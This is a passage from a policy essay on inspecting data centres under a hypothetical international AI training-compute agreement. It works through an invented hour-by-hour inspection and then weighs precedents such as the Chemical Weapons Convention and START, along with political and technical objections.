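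An AI agreement can take most of its limits on inspectors from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors under the convention may not record information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The host sees the draft report and can ask the OPCW to remove confidential details, but the OPCW makes the decision. The convention also bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the team. This rule would remove one of Iraq's complaints about UNSCOM, but in an agreement between the United States and China it would exclude many of the people who know the machines best.

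### A classified data centre, hour by hour

Suppose that an agreement bans unreported training runs above 10^26 operations. An intelligence agency has a declared data centre with 40,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. It says that they study satellite pictures in ten separate blocks of 4,000 chips. Another government has a tip that the agency has spent the last 90 days training one very large model. (All these figures are invented.)

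At full speed the whole site could have done about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so inspectors cannot clear the agency by counting chips. But a single block could have done only 3.1 × 10^25. A forbidden run would have needed at least four blocks working together, and blocks that train one model have to keep sending each other updates. Inspectors can therefore check for such a run by measuring how much data left each block, without reading any of it. The agreement caps each block's outgoing data at one gigabyte a day, and sealed meters record the total. The cap does not limit the pictures coming in, and the written answers going out take up little space.

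| Hour | What happens | What the host covers | What the inspectors measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The host and the panel receive the request, and the freeze begins | Nothing yet | The meters are already running |
| 2 | The panel lets the request stand. Two inspectors based in the country arrive, and one goes in with an escort | Screens and papers along the route | Vehicles and equipment leaving |
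| 6 | Six more inspectors arrive for a safety briefing | Staff names, whiteboards, labels on machines | Exits, as before |
| 8 | The host objects to a chip count, and the panel overrules it by hour 10 | The machine hall, until the ruling | Exits, as before |
| 10–16 | Inspectors count 1,250 racks of servers and open 30 at random | Everything in the racks except the chips | Number and type of chips |
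| 16–20 | Inspectors check the seals and compare the meter records with the daily hashes | The data itself | Gigabytes leaving each block each day |
| 20–23 | The host reads the draft report | Any protected detail, if the panel agrees | Nothing new |
| 24 | The team leaves | The exact chip count, which stays with the inspectorate | Nothing new |

Inspecting a random sample of racks takes less time and exposes less than inspecting every rack. If one rack in ten held more or faster chips than the agency had declared, a random sample of 30 racks would miss all of them only about 4 per cent of the time.

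The meters show whether the blocks could train a model together. A full update for a model with a trillion weights is about two terabytes, which would take a block more than five years to send at one gigabyte a day. Even if engineers compressed the update a hundredfold, sending it would take 20 days. The blocks could then exchange at most four updates in 90 days, almost certainly too few to train a model.

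Now suppose one block sent out 300 gigabytes in one day. The agency says it was backing up pictures but will not show them. The inspectors can still rule out a joint run at this site, because the other nine blocks stayed under the cap. But 300 gigabytes could hold a half-trained model of 150 billion weights on its way to another data centre. The agency would have to offer some other proof, perhaps by letting one member of the panel look at the file. If it offers none, the report should list the question as open.

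A technician could get around the meters by carrying disks between blocks, so the machines would also need sealed ports, or the doors between blocks would need cameras. A single block running at full speed would take 289 days to reach the limit, so a clean 90-day record does not rule out a slower run.

An undeclared site would have no meters, but inspectors would only need to establish that the chips were there. If states must declare every large cluster, as Scher and colleagues propose, 40,000 undeclared chips would be a breach whatever they were used for. Covering every screen in the building would not hide them. In H100-type servers they would weigh about 650 tonnes, so the host would struggle to move them in a day.

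### Objections

Major powers may refuse such rules. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and President Trump has said that he opposes international regulation. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives members the right to have any location inspected within days. But the convention is a weaker precedent because nobody uses that right, which made it easier to accept.

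The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons is a better model. Scher and colleagues note that it led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. An AI agreement could likewise give each side a yearly quota of visits it could make without accusing the other of a violation, starting with unclassified sites. Both governments would then find out whether the rules worked before they had to rely on them in a crisis.

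A government might accept inspection in principle and still fear what the inspectors would learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced the Oxford report, describes the ideal as a scheme that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Covers and single-purpose meters come fairly close to this ideal for what is on the computers, but they protect the building much less, because an inspector who has checked the power supply knows what to bomb. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, so the location of a large site may not be much of a secret, though its weak points are. Inspectors could leave all plans and diagrams on the premises, as they do with sensitive plant designs in Iran.

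The MIRI draft makes this fear harder to answer. In it, Scher and colleagues call for states to gather their chips into fewer places, partly because such sites are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". A defence ministry that read this would have good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from its sites' electrical transformers. Governments that want access to one another's classified sites should probably promise not to attack them, and agree beforehand what inspectors may check if a site is attacked anyway.

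Critics are right that the technical tools are immature. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round chip features, network taps and sensors, including the meters in the example, until researchers make substantial progress. Counting chips and looking for undeclared clusters require much less new technology. Governments could therefore begin by limiting the number of chips at each site, then add rules about their use as the instruments improved. Such a limit would be crude and would restrict harmless work along with dangerous training.

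If chips could reliably record their own work, inspectors would have little to measure in the machine hall and might seldom need to go in. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip-based controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since that estimate appeared in 2024. They also point out that an owner could evade some remote checks by not updating the chips' built-in software. Even a perfect chip could record only its own activity, so someone would still have to go inside to check a tip that a classified building held undeclared chips.
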